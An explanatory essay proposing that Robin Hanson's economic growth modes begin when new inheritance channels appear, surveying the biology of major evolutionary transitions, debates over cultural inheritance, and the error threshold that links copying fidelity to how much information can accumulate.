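# Major evolutionary transitions in information transmission as a model for economic growth modes

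## Growth modes, inheritance and the proposal that joins them

A growth mode is a long period in which the economy, or a stand-in such as population, doubles at a roughly steady pace. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes all of economic history as a short sequence of growth modes, each far faster than the one before. In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used the phrase "major transition" to mean a change in the way living things store information and transmit it to their successors. They were writing about the history of life and had no theory of economic growth, but one can combine the two ideas and propose that a new growth mode begins when a new way of passing on useful information comes into use.

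### Hanson's growth modes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, T, is then constant, and a quantity that starts at N reaches N × 2^(t/T) after t years. T can be calculated from two figures by dividing the time between them by the number of doublings. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson puts the population at about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and about 4 million people on the eve of farming. That 400-fold rise is roughly 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years or so. The population therefore grew by about 0.0003 percent a year, compared with 4.7 percent for an economy that doubles every 15 years.

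*What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (Hanson 2022) gives the rounded doubling times in the table below. The counts of doublings come from the 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay.

| Mode | What is growing | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brain | About 30 million years | 16 |
| Foraging | Human population | About 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | Human population | About 1,000 years | 7 |
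| Industry | World economic output | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Each change of mode increased the growth rate by a factor of 60 to 250 and took less time than one doubling under the old mode.

The measure changes twice down the table. The change between foraging and industry causes fairly little trouble. Hanson (1998) points out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that people lived near subsistence for most of history, so better ways of producing things mainly increased the population and hardly made people richer. Population is therefore a reasonable guide to output until the last century or so, when wealth began to grow faster than population.

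Hanson concedes that growth in brain size is not obviously growth in world product. He includes it for reference, reasoning that an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large brain. He calculated the growth rate from two trends. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to body volume raised to the power 2/3 doubled about every 50 million years. Growth rates add, so brain size grew at 1/50 + (2/3)/70 doublings per million years, or one doubling about every 34 million years.

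The estimated doubling time for the industrial mode depends on the formula. When Hanson modelled world output as a sum of exponential curves, he needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, dominant from about 1730 to 1903, for which he had no natural interpretation. A more flexible formula, in which neighbouring modes can reinforce or displace each other, made the extra mode unnecessary, but it gave industry a doubling time of 6.3 years and had it overtaking the older economy only in 2020. Under this formula, the observed doubling time of 15 years is a halfway stage in a slow changeover. Both formulas fit the data about equally well.

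### The quality of the early figures

The prehistoric data are poor. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson dismissed the ecologist Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates as speculations and used two newer ones instead: about ten thousand people at 2 million BC, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, criticizes both. Genetic evidence reflects only the breeding population from which living people descend, which may not have included everyone alive at the time. The half million looks like an arithmetic error, because the area and population density in the original source multiply to 9.65 million.

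For the period after 10,000 BC, Hanson's series relies on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls many of the atlas's estimates "little more than guesses" and adds that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of its economy. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer the economy from the population. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the figures for 10,000 to 400 BC in one standard series to a single speculative paragraph. He thinks we can be confident about only one of the accelerations in the table, the one around the Industrial Revolution.

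The scheme's average doubling time for foragers holds up rather well despite this, because it depends on the number of doublings, which is not very sensitive to errors in the endpoints. Halving or doubling Hanson's starting population changes that number by one, which moves the doubling time to about 207,000 or 262,000 years. Even Deevey's discarded figures (125,000 people in 1 million BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC) give about 206,000 years. No plausible error of this kind would bring the doubling time near a thousand years.

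The term "growth mode" implies steady growth, and the slow, steady growth seen among foragers may be only the average of a very unsteady history. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) note that most of the forager groups in their ethnographic sample grew by 1 to 2 percent a year. At such rates a hundred people would become billions in less than two thousand years, so there must have been repeated crashes that the long-run record doesn't show. They simulated a population that boomed and collapsed every 50 to 100 years, generated the radiocarbon record it would have left, and found that the cycles did not appear in it. They also argue that the long-run average follows the productivity of the environment. If they are right, growth in the foraging mode partly reflects climate and habitat, and reflects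 accumulating skill less than Hanson's scheme requires.

Radiocarbon evidence also makes it harder to say that farming itself changed the pace of growth. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, an analysis of dates from the past 12,000 years, puts long-term population growth at 0.04 percent a year for most of that period, and finds the same rate in societies taking up farming as in foraging societies of the same date. At that rate a population doubles in about 1,700 years, so foragers in this period were growing at something like Hanson's farming pace without farming. The smoothing that Tallavaara and Jørgensen describe affects this evidence too, and it would be rash to abandon the farming mode because of it.

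### Inheritance, copying, variation and selection

Inheritance is the passing of information from predecessors to successors. An inheritance system is a store of information and the means of copying it to successors and using it. An inheritance channel is the route the information takes, such as DNA copying, imitation or writing. Copying is rarely perfect, and the resulting differences are called variation. Selection occurs when some variants leave more copies than others because of what they do. When copying, variation and selection happen repeatedly, useful information builds up without anyone having to plan it.

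The ability of some adults to digest milk is a genetic example. Mammals normally stop producing lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, as they grow up. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* associates continued production in Europeans with a change from C to T in a single letter of DNA, some 14,000 letters away from the lactase gene. Laboratory work indicates that the change can affect the gene's activity directly. Parents passed the new letter to their children through the ordinary copying of DNA. In hard times, carriers could live partly on milk and probably left more descendants. According to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*, the trait was rare or absent in most Neolithic European populations, had reached 72 percent in medieval Germany, and is at 71 to 80 percent in Germany and Austria today. The rise took place somewhere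 between 3000 BC and AD 1200, which is quick by genetic standards. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) reports that no single-gene trait has undergone stronger selection in Europe and several other regions in the past 10,000 years.

Violin making shows the same pattern in a craft. *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin* (Nia, Jain and colleagues, 2015) reports measurements of 470 instruments from the workshops of the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri families in Cremona. Over about two centuries, the f-holes, the two curved openings in the front of the violin, grew roughly 30 percent longer, and the power of the instrument's lowest resonance rose by roughly 60 percent. Makers copied earlier violins by hand, which always brings "a little error", as co-author Nicholas Makris says in MIT's profile of him. Makers and players preferred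 the louder instruments, which became the models for the next ones. Nia and colleagues calculated that the f-holes changed slowly enough for small copying errors to account for the whole trend. Some radical nineteenth-century redesigns fell outside the range such errors could produce, and they performed worse. Makers may still have sometimes lengthened the holes on purpose. Makris says in an MIT account of the work that we can't tell whether they understood what they were doing, only that they knew which instrument was better to copy.

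The history of milk involves both kinds of inheritance. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* draws on about 7,000 fat residues from ancient pots and finds that milk was widely used from the Neolithic onwards, when few Europeans had the single-letter DNA variant that helps adults digest it. Dairying, which people learned from one another, had spread across the continent long before that variant became common.

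The proposal depends on the fact that different channels carry information at different speeds. Biology adds the idea that the channels themselves can change. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith said that what really matters in evolution is the transmission of information, and that the way it is transmitted occasionally changes. His example was sex, after which an organism received its information from two parents instead of one. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry added a second theme, which is that in many transitions, units that had reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes critics' complaint that the two themes do not always coincide, since human language is on the original list of transitions but did not create a larger organism of this kind. The proposal about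 growth uses only the theme of information.

### The proposal

The proposal is that a new growth mode begins when a new inheritance channel comes into use for information that helps its holders survive or produce. Under a purely statistical definition, like the one behind Hanson's curve-fitting, a new mode begins whenever growth jumps to a new steady rate, whatever the cause. The proposal defines the mode by the channel instead, so the jump in growth is a prediction that can be checked against the historical record.

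One reason to define modes by cause is that the statistics do not establish how many modes there have been, as the stray 58-year mode shows, or even that there have been any. Roodman fits the history of world output with a single equation in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, and on his graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as "gentle undulations". His equation fits the high output of 1820 somewhat poorly, and in a comment on Garfinkel's essay he allows that growth may well accelerate in episodes, though he has seen no parsimonious theory of why it would. The rare arrival of new channels is a candidate for such a theory, but someone would still have to turn it into equations.

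A cause may also be visible before its effects are. In Hanson's account, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing sector inside a large, slow-growing economy, and for a long time it barely affects total output. He gives scientific journals as a possible example. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. If a sector with a 15-year doubling time starts at a thousandth of the size of an economy with a 100-year doubling time, it will take about 175 years to reach the same size. Someone who knew which kind of change to look for could in principle see the new mode near its start, generations before it became noticeable in total output.

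Extrapolating from the statistics of past growth modes, Hanson expects another jump within about 150 years, to an economy that doubles in weeks or months. The statistics don't indicate what would cause it, but his view of what caused the earlier jumps offers a clue. He thinks all four came from better ways of spreading innovations rather than creating them, so he has come to doubt a scenario from his own book, *The Age of Em*, in which faster growth comes mainly from something other than better spreading.

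Hanson also comes closest to the proposal. He uses the term "meta-innovation" for an innovation that changes how fast other innovations accumulate. The first two of the four he lists are natural selection and culture, which are both inheritance systems. The other two are farming and industry, and whether they fit as well is far less clear. He does not mention Maynard Smith or Szathmáry in that discussion. William Benzon's *Stagnation and Beyond* (2019), a working paper on economic growth, starts from culture. Benzon and the late David Hays had earlier divided cultural history into four "ranks", beginning with speech and writing, and here he calls them major transitions in cultural life. But the paper is about why new ideas have become so expensive, and he does not match the ranks to doubling times.

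Two other works make part of the connection, but neither defines a growth mode by its channel. Roodman cites Szathmáry's later list of transitions, which ends with language, as a reason to doubt that growth models apply to the time before people could talk. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* groups the biological transitions with printing, telecommunication, computers and the internet as innovations that speed the spread of information.

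On a strong reading of the proposal, every new channel starts a new mode. This has apparent counterexamples, since Hanson lists sex, language, writing and electronic computing among the innovations that did not seem to change the growth rate when they appeared. On a weaker reading, every new mode began with a new channel, but some new channels don't start a mode. This is easier to defend, but it loses much of the appeal of a causal definition, because a new channel would no longer be enough to identify a new mode. We would also need to know which properties of a channel affect growth.

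Hindsight is a danger on either reading. People have developed so many new ways to teach, keep records and trade in the last ten thousand years that a search around almost any acceleration in growth will find a channel to credit for it. The proposal is therefore testable only if researchers can decide whether a channel is new without first looking at the growth figures.

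## What makes an inheritance system new

Biologists have argued since 1995 about which events count as major transitions. Their debate did not involve economic growth, so it is a good place to look for a way to define a new inheritance system without relying on growth figures. One difficulty is that many biologists think language, the transition closest to economic history, does not qualify.

### The eight transitions of 1995

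Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, ask what changed in the information at each of the eight transitions and whether units that had reproduced separately merged into a larger whole. The table simplifies their answers. Its last column shows how Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the list.

| 1995 transition | What changed in storing, copying or using information | Did separate units merge? | 2015 list |
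|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to protocells | Molecules pass to offspring in groups | Yes | Kept |
| Separate genes to chromosomes | Linked genes copy together | Yes | Part of protocells |
| RNA to DNA and proteins | DNA stores information, and a code translates it into proteins | No | Kept, as the genetic code |
| Prokaryotic to eukaryotic cells | Partners inside one cell reproduce in step | Yes | Kept |
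| Asexual clones to sexual populations | Offspring combine genes from two parents | Not into a new organism | Part of eukaryotic cells |
| Single cells to plants, animals and fungi | Cells pass on more reliably which genes are active | Yes | Kept |
| Solitary animals to colonies with sterile castes | Members learn from one another | Yes | Kept |
| Primate societies to human societies with language | Symbols and grammar carry information | No | Kept |

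The first replicators were loose molecules that could copy themselves. When membranes enclosed groups of them to form protocells, the molecules in each group passed to the next generation together. The genes inside a protocell still competed, since one that copied itself quickly could crowd out others that the cell needed. Linking genes into chromosomes ended this competition by making them copy at the same time, and gave each daughter cell a better chance of receiving a full set.

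The move to DNA and proteins set up the chemistry that cells use today. In his interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith described an earlier period in which RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, both carried information and sped up reactions as enzymes do. DNA later took over the storage, and proteins took over most of the enzyme work. The genetic code determines which protein sequence a gene's sequence produces. Jablonka and Lamb count the switch to DNA and the origin of the code as two events, and nobody has established which came first. The switch to DNA changed how cells stored and copied information, while the code changed how they used it.

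Prokaryotes are simple cells such as bacteria. Eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus, arose when one cell took in others that became its mitochondria, which supply its energy. Sex allowed an organism to inherit genes from different lineages. It also reduced the chance that a parent's gene would reach a given offspring from near certainty to 50 percent. Sexual organisms depend on one another to reproduce, but a population does not reproduce as a unit.

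An animal's cells carry the same DNA but differ from one another because a dividing cell passes on a record of which genes are active. Single-celled organisms already did this, and multicellular ones do it more reliably. In an ant colony, whole animals have joined into a larger unit, and most of them do not breed. Language arose in existing primate societies without joining individuals into a new unit.

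Jablonka and Lamb count ten major transitions, after splitting the transition to DNA and proteins in two and adding the evolution of the nervous system. They find a definite additional type of hereditary information in only three: the arrival of DNA, social learning in animal groups, and language. The others mostly regrouped or reorganized information that organisms were already passing on. If a growth mode requires a new inheritance channel, most of the ten transitions are irrelevant as models for one.

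### The revision of 2015

Szathmáry's revised list has seven entries. He divides each transition into phases: a larger unit forms, mechanisms arise that hold it together, and then it evolves further. Two former entries became parts of other transitions. Chromosomes are now a late phase of the protocell, and sex is part of the origin of the eukaryotic cell. He argues against a separate entry for sex because a mating pair does not become a component of anything larger or produce mating pairs as offspring, but he allows that a fuller account of how eukaryotes arose might restore it. He added an entry for plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis, because cells acquired them much later than mitochondria.

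The revised table has one column for changes in individuality and another for new ways of storing, using and transmitting information. The biologist David Queller had remarked that the theory might be two books combined, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. Szathmáry accepts this and calls the dual approach "a feature rather than a bug". Every entry in his table has something in both columns, although the fit is sometimes loose. Plastids have the same informational novelty as the eukaryotic cell, a genome made up of cooperating compartments. He counts the genetic code as a merger because he thinks cells with partly different codes came together and combined them, after which neither part could work alone again. Jablonka and Lamb find no merger there, and whether there is one evidently depends on which units one has in mind.

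Szathmáry also records "limited transitions", which have the usual features of a major transition but did not lead to a great diversity of descendants. In his table, animal cultures are the limited transition listed next to human language. In his view, biologists can tell that a transition is under way when separate units join, benefit from each other's functions and show some novelty in inheritance, but they can tell only later whether it is a major one. Similarly, an observer of an economy may be able to identify a new inheritance channel from the way it works without knowing how much it will matter.

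### Limited and unlimited heredity

Heredity requires offspring to resemble their parents in some respect that could have been different. Fire multiplies without heredity. As Maynard Smith observed, the colour and heat of a flame depend on the conditions around it, not on whether a match or a burner lit it. Szathmáry, in *The evolution of replicators* (2000), calls heredity limited when the number of possible types is smaller than, or about equal to, the number of individuals, and unlimited when the possible types far outnumber the individuals.

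Unlimited heredity comes from combining units in different orders. A chain of k units, each of one of n kinds, can have n^k different sequences. DNA has four kinds of unit, so a chain of 10 has 4^10, or about a million, possible sequences, and a chain of 100 has about 1.6 × 10^60. One copy of each of these would together weigh more than ten trillion Earths. If a replicator preserves only how many units of each kind it contains, and not their order, the number of types falls to (n + k − 1)! / ((n − 1)! k!), which is 176,851 for 100 units of four kinds. Droplets of fatty molecules that grow by helping to make more of the same molecules, and then divide, would have this sort of heredity. For them the formula gives an upper limit, because not every mixture would be stable.

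Several real systems have limited heredity. Prions, proteins that make other proteins fold into the same shape, can transmit only a few shapes. Cell membranes grow by taking up material that matches what they already contain, so each type produces more of the same type, but the biologist Thomas Cavalier-Smith identified only 18. Chemists have built short chains that copy themselves unit by unit, much as DNA does. Without enzymes to separate them, longer chains stick to their copies, so the variety stays small. Szathmáry's two examples of unlimited heredity are genes and the ideas that people pass on through language.

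In a limited system, selection soon finds the best available type and can make no further improvement, whereas an unlimited system always has untried types. Most possible sequences are useless, however, so their number does not indicate how quickly a population will find good ones. New inheritance systems usually begin with limited heredity and become unlimited later, so requiring unlimited heredity would exclude some of them in their early stages.

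### Genetic, epigenetic, behavioural and symbolic inheritance

Jablonka and Lamb define hereditary transmission without mentioning DNA. It occurs when a receiver reconstructs a state of the sender, exactly or with slight changes, and when differences between senders lead to similar differences between receivers. They distinguish four kinds of inheritance that meet this definition:

- Genetic inheritance passes on DNA sequences.
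- Epigenetic inheritance passes on differences that do not depend on the DNA sequence. Cells can transmit chemical marks that affect the activity of a gene. In ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, new structures on the cell surface take their form from the old ones.
- Behavioural inheritance works through social learning, when animals learn from others by watching what they do or what comes of it. Jablonka and Lamb think that groups of birds and mammals fall apart if it stops.
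- Symbolic inheritance works through language and other systems of symbols.

Newer kinds of inheritance have joined the older ones without replacing them, and humans have all four. Similarly, *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* describes how complex organisms live alongside simpler ones after a transition.

Jablonka and Lamb regard the evolution of the nervous system as a major transition that everyone, themselves included, had overlooked, because a nervous system carries information between the cells of one body and not from one generation to the next. Nervous systems became important for heredity once animals could learn from each other's behaviour. A new way of processing information may thus appear long before the inheritance channel it makes possible.

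The number of channels also depends on how one divides them. *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) builds on Jablonka and Lamb but sorts information mainly by whether it resides in genomes, in epigenetic changes, in brains, or outside the body. It adds a fifth level for information created by computer algorithms. Jablonka and Lamb class both speech and writing as symbolic. Sorting by location instead groups remembered speech with everything else that animals learn, and writing with scent marks. An economic historian who thinks writing started a growth mode can therefore call writing a new channel under one scheme but not under the other.

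### Two kinds of event on one list

The main criticism of the 1995 list is that it mixes two kinds of event. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* (La, Grochau‐Wright et al., 2025) traces the mixture to the history of the idea. When Maynard Smith first wrote about transitions, in 1988, he wanted to explain why life has nested levels, with genes inside cells, cells inside bodies and bodies inside colonies. Changes in how information is transmitted became part of the framework later.

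La and colleagues prefer to study only transitions in individuality, the events in which separate units merged. They consider these a natural kind, a group of events that belong together because they share problems and solutions. In any cooperating group, a member can gain by taking more than it contributes. If the group evolves ways to restrain cheats, cooperation can deepen. Some members then specialize in survival and others in reproduction, until none can do both alone. This explanation fits cells in a body and insects in a colony, but not the genetic code or language, which did not change the unit on which selection acts.

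The stricter criterion shortens the list considerably, removing sex and language. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* lists four uncontroversial cases: protocells, eukaryotic cells, multicellular organisms, and animal societies with sterile castes. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* lists only three standard examples, omitting protocells.

Robin and colleagues include both kinds of event but name them separately. "Fusions" combine units that used to reproduce independently, and "information leaps" introduce new ways of storing or transmitting information. The first cells with chromosomes were a fusion, while the switch from RNA to DNA was an information leap. Naming the two kinds separately stops people from confusing them, but it does not show that they have a common explanation.

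The proposal about growth modes has to use information leaps, because a list of fusions would leave out both DNA and language, and its most recent entry would be the animal colony. But the proposal then can't rely on the unity that La and colleagues find in fusions. Nobody has shown that information leaps go through the same stages or have the same causes, so what happened after one leap is weak evidence about what will happen after another.

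In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) suggest that transitions may share a change in the structure of inheritance that alters what can evolve afterwards. They also warn that proposed transitions in the evolution of the mind tend to favour whatever makes humans unusual. The later benefits of a transition cannot explain its origin, because selection acts only on present advantages. For example, the usefulness of language once everyone has it does not explain why anyone began to speak.

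The effects of a transition may also come very late. Robin and colleagues note that eukaryotic cells appear in the fossil record perhaps 1.6 billion years ago and then remained a minor part of a bacterial world for around a billion years. Large plants and animals needed eukaryotic cells but also other changes, possibly including more oxygen in the air. Robin and colleagues expect information leaps to start slowly as well, since the first animals that could learn would have known little more than their ancestors. If economic channels behave like this, a new one could appear long before the acceleration it helps to cause, and matching their dates would be a poor test of the proposal.

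### Why language is the hard case

Language is the clearest case of a new information system since DNA, but it is the least convincing case of a new individual, because people who share a language still have their own children and can move between groups. Jablonka and Lamb conclude that a linguistic community is still a social group, though one that has acquired a new type of information.

Szathmáry agrees that human society is not an individual in the sense that an animal or a beehive is, and that human groups are too short-lived for a major transition in a purely biological sense. Still, he finds many of the usual ingredients of a major transition. Language lets people who are not close relatives cooperate on a large scale and negotiate who does what. Grandmothers resemble a non-breeding caste because they no longer reproduce but help raise grandchildren. Groups also prosper or decline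 because of their customs, so selection between groups can act on culture. None of this makes a society reproduce as a unit. The best reason to keep language on the list of major transitions is that it provides a new inheritance system, but the stricter criterion does not count this.

Language is also hard to separate from the channels that came before it. Jablonka and Lamb think the earliest human communication was entirely learned. As it became more important, selection favoured people who picked up parts of it quickly and accurately, and some of what people once had to learn became partly genetic. Modern children therefore acquire language through both genes and learning.

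People inherit both a language, with its sounds, words and grammar, and the information expressed in it. A child can learn the language almost perfectly yet forget most of what people have said in it. Growth depends mainly on the information, but much of the best evidence for faithful cultural inheritance concerns the language.

### Whether culture is really inherited

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, objects that culture is a system of inheritance only as a metaphor or an idealization. The argument uses the Price equation, which divides any change in the average of a trait into two parts:

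w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

In Nettle's example, z measures how unpredictable a person's songs are, and w is the number of people who learn from that person. The left side of the equation is the change in average unpredictability between generations, multiplied by the average number of learners. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the effect of selection, which is positive if people with unpredictable songs attract more learners. The last term, the effect of transmission, is the average of the changes that learners make to what they have heard, with more weight given to singers with more learners.

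The two parts can conflict. Suppose one singer has a score of 4 and one learner, and another a score of 6 and three learners. The average score is 5, the average number of learners is 2, and the covariance is +1, so selection favours complicated songs. Now suppose every learner simplifies the song by one point. The transmission term is then (1 × −1 + 3 × −1) / 2 = −2, and the right-hand side adds up to −1. Dividing by the average number of learners gives a change of −0.5, so the average score falls to 4.5 and songs become simpler despite selection.

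In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because DNA copying is faithful and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness. A lasting trend in an inherited trait is therefore good evidence of selection. But people forget, simplify, embellish and improve what they learn. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five predecessors. In one version learners preferred simple songs, in another they chose songs at random but simplified them, and in a third they preferred complicated songs but simplified them even more. Average complexity fell in almost the same way in all three.

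Nettle also objects that inheritance requires identifiable ancestors and descendants. Two researchers who send drafts back and forth influence each other repeatedly, so neither is the ancestor and nobody can count their cultural offspring. The distinctive sounds of a native language fit inheritance much better, because children learn them early from people who already speak the language and change them little afterwards. Creoles, which develop among people with no common language, fit only partly. Their speakers may inherit words and sounds, but they work out the forms of words among themselves.

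The violins of Cremona suggest that the proposal can hold despite the point about selection. The trend toward longer f-holes belongs to the selection term if makers lengthened them only by accident and players chose the louder instruments, but part of it belongs to the transmission term if makers sometimes lengthened them on purpose. In both cases the next maker started from an instrument with longer holes, and the improvement accumulated. An account of economic growth depends on this accumulation, and much less on whether selection or deliberate improvement produced it.

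Nettle also cites more troubling evidence. In transmission-chain experiments, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Each participant has one successor, so selection is impossible. After a few steps the story often has little in common with the original, and the changes go in consistent directions. If every story drifted towards the same few forms, the differences between the originals would disappear. There would then be little inheritance left by Jablonka and Lamb's definition, and variety would be limited as it is in Szathmáry's self-copying droplets.

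Whole languages are clearly passed on more faithfully than this. Nettle opens with a person of Japanese descent who grows up in California speaking English, while her cousin in Japan grows up speaking Japanese. Differences between languages persist for many generations. Speakers hear their language constantly from many people, whereas participants in the experiments may encounter a story once. People evidently inherit some parts of culture faithfully and mostly reinvent others. Productive knowledge could belong to either group, and evidence about phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, does not show which group recipes or tools belong to.

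One way to solve the problem of two-way influence is to treat the songs, rather than the singers, as ancestors and descendants, since a later performance cannot influence an earlier one. Nettle replies that people would then be merely the environment in which songs reproduce, so humans would no longer have a second inheritance system. That matters for some theories of human evolution, but an economy can accumulate techniques whether we say that people inherit them or that the techniques inherit from one another. Nettle also points out that a performance may owe something to hundreds of earlier ones, in which case nobody can say which were its parents. This objection is stronger because, where it applies, researchers cannot measure selection, and a claim that selection improved a technique is very hard to check.

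### Five tests for a new inheritance system

The biological literature has no single agreed test for whether an inheritance system is new, but five tests can be drawn from it. "Older system" here means whichever inheritance system the new one is compared with.

1. The new system has a distinct store. This comes directly from the 1995 emphasis on how living things store information, and Jablonka and Lamb also look for new types of storage.
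2. Copying does not depend on the older system, in the sense that a difference in the new store can pass to successors while the contents of the older store stay the same. Jablonka and Lamb look for variation that is independent of DNA differences. Extending this to every pair of old and new systems is an inference. Complete independence would be too much to ask, because speech needs a brain that genes help to build.
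3. Heredity is unlimited. The concept comes from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, but they count limited systems as inheritance systems too, so making it a requirement is an inference.
4. Fidelity is high enough for selection to accumulate changes. Szathmáry explains that copying errors would have kept the earliest replicators very short. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, ask only that offspring can resemble their parents more than chance would predict, which is a weaker condition.
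5. Successors later come to depend on the new system. In the 1995 account, the parts of a new whole lose the ability to reproduce alone, and Szathmáry describes the enlarged genetic code as locked in. Applying this to inheritance systems in general is an inference by analogy.

These tests are narrower than the 1995 definition. Maynard Smith gave sex as an example of a change in the transmission of information, but it fails the first test because sexual and asexual organisms both store their genes in DNA. Dependence takes time to develop, so a young system can pass the other four tests before anyone can know whether its users will become unable to do without it.

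Writing outside this debate, van der Wijngaart proposes in *Which Structures Carry Information?* that structures carry information if they replicate, vary, continue as lineages, and lead to different products when they differ. The criterion applies to a record of which physical structures caused which others, without labels for genes or messages. In a made-up history of cooks, recipes do not qualify if the cooks only teach them, but do once the cooks also modify them, teach the new versions and prepare the dishes.

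Van der Wijngaart also tried the criterion on simulated programs that copy themselves. It picked out a candidate family of information carriers in all 39 of the final runs in which programs reproduced. In 30,422 swaps, one program replaced another at birth, and the time to first division followed the inserted program 96.2 percent of the time. The full test, set out in advance, failed in two runs, and van der Wijngaart attributes the failures to how the designated family was defined. The results suggest that one can look for inheritance without first deciding where to find it, but they have not yet shown that the criterion rejects structures that carry no hereditary information. The criterion also does not indicate whether an inheritance system is new.

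#### DNA

DNA is a different molecule from RNA, the older system, and more stable, so it provides a distinct store. It is less certain whether DNA was copied independently at first. Robin and colleagues describe a hypothesis that viruses began converting their RNA into DNA to escape the defences of the cells they invaded. If those viruses still had to go through RNA to reproduce, DNA would not yet have passed the second test. It passed once cells could copy DNA directly into DNA, as they do today.

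DNA has unlimited heredity, but so does RNA if the chains are long enough. The two differ in how long a chain can usefully become. Robin and colleagues think RNA's high error rate restricts it to virus-sized genomes, and some viruses have fewer than ten genes. DNA made much larger genomes possible, so it also meets the test of fidelity. Finally, all modern cells depend on DNA. Viruses with RNA genomes still exist, but they reproduce inside cells that have DNA.

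The genetic code does not by itself count as a new inheritance system. Jablonka and Lamb find that it added no type of hereditary information and did not change transmission between generations. It changed how cells used the information they already had, with enormous consequences. A major improvement in how information is used therefore need not involve a new inheritance system, and the same may be true in economic history.

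#### Spoken language

Whether spoken language counts as a new inheritance system depends on what it is compared with. Unlike genes, it is stored in the brain, and people can acquire different languages without any relevant genetic difference, as the cousins in California and Japan did. It is less clearly distinct from imitation, because the brain stores both what people see and what they hear. But speech lets people pass on things that nobody present can demonstrate, such as what to do in a drought, so its copying is at least partly independent of imitation.

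Spoken language has unlimited heredity. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 strings of twenty words. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, 10^36 would remain, far more than people could ever say. Its weakest point is fidelity. Speakers transmit the sounds and common words of a language very well, but a story can become unrecognizable after a few retellings. Spoken knowledge probably accumulates only where people repeat it, teach it or check it against results.

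Dependence on language is easy to see today, since people could hardly run a large society without it. It would have been much harder to see among the first speakers, who could still fall back on gesture and imitation. So spoken language passes all five tests when compared with genes, with some doubt about fidelity, but it is less clearly new when compared with imitation. If Hanson is right that the arrival of language did not speed up growth, passing these tests is not enough to start a growth mode.

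## How fidelity and capacity set the pace of accumulation

New inheritance systems can differ enormously in how much information they can hold and how quickly they can add to it. Biologists and anthropologists have formulas for how copying errors hold back accumulation. In the best-known of these, better copying matters much more than stronger selection or a larger population.

### The error threshold

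In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a message can be before copying errors destroy it faster than selection can preserve it. Suppose that a molecule is L symbols long and that each symbol has a probability u of coming out wrong in a copy. The chance that the whole copy is perfect is (1 − u)^L. Suppose also that the best sequence makes s times as many copies of itself as its competitors do on average. Only the perfect copies keep this advantage, so the best sequence can hold its place only if

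s(1 − u)^L > 1, or roughly L < ln(s)/u

This limit is called the error threshold. If s is 10 and u is 0.01, ln(s) is about 2.3 and the longest message that selection can maintain is about 230 symbols. At that length only one copy in ten is perfect, so the tenfold advantage just offsets the loss from miscopying. If u is 10^-9 instead, the limit is about 2.3 billion symbols. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a symbol from a four-letter alphabet carries two bits, so the first message could hold about 460 bits and the second about 4.6 billion.

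The error rate affects this limit much more than selection does. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the longest message ten times longer, but raising the best sequence's advantage, s, from 10 to 100 only doubles it, because the limit depends on the logarithm of s. To maintain 2.3 billion symbols with an error rate of 0.01, the best sequence would need an advantage of e^23,000,000, which no organism could have.

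The threshold is also sharp. Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024), in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, simulated populations of 1,000 organisms in which every parent had two offspring, u was 0.01 and any error was fatal. By the exact formula, a population with 68 symbols grows by about 1 percent a generation, and one with 69 symbols shrinks by about 0.03 percent. In the simulation, the population with 69 symbols declined, but only after a great many generations.

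Real organisms survive many errors. When Velten and colleagues assume that offspring can survive one error but not two, their condition allows 167 symbols instead of 68. This overstates the limit, because the calculation starts each generation without errors, whereas real errors are inherited and accumulate. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats the threshold as a balance between mutation and selection, and puts the limit at 1/(uh), where h is the fraction by which each error reduces reproduction. If each error reduces reproduction by 10 percent and u is 0.01, the limit is 1,000 symbols. The limit depends on how harmful errors are, but in every version a lower error rate allows a longer message.

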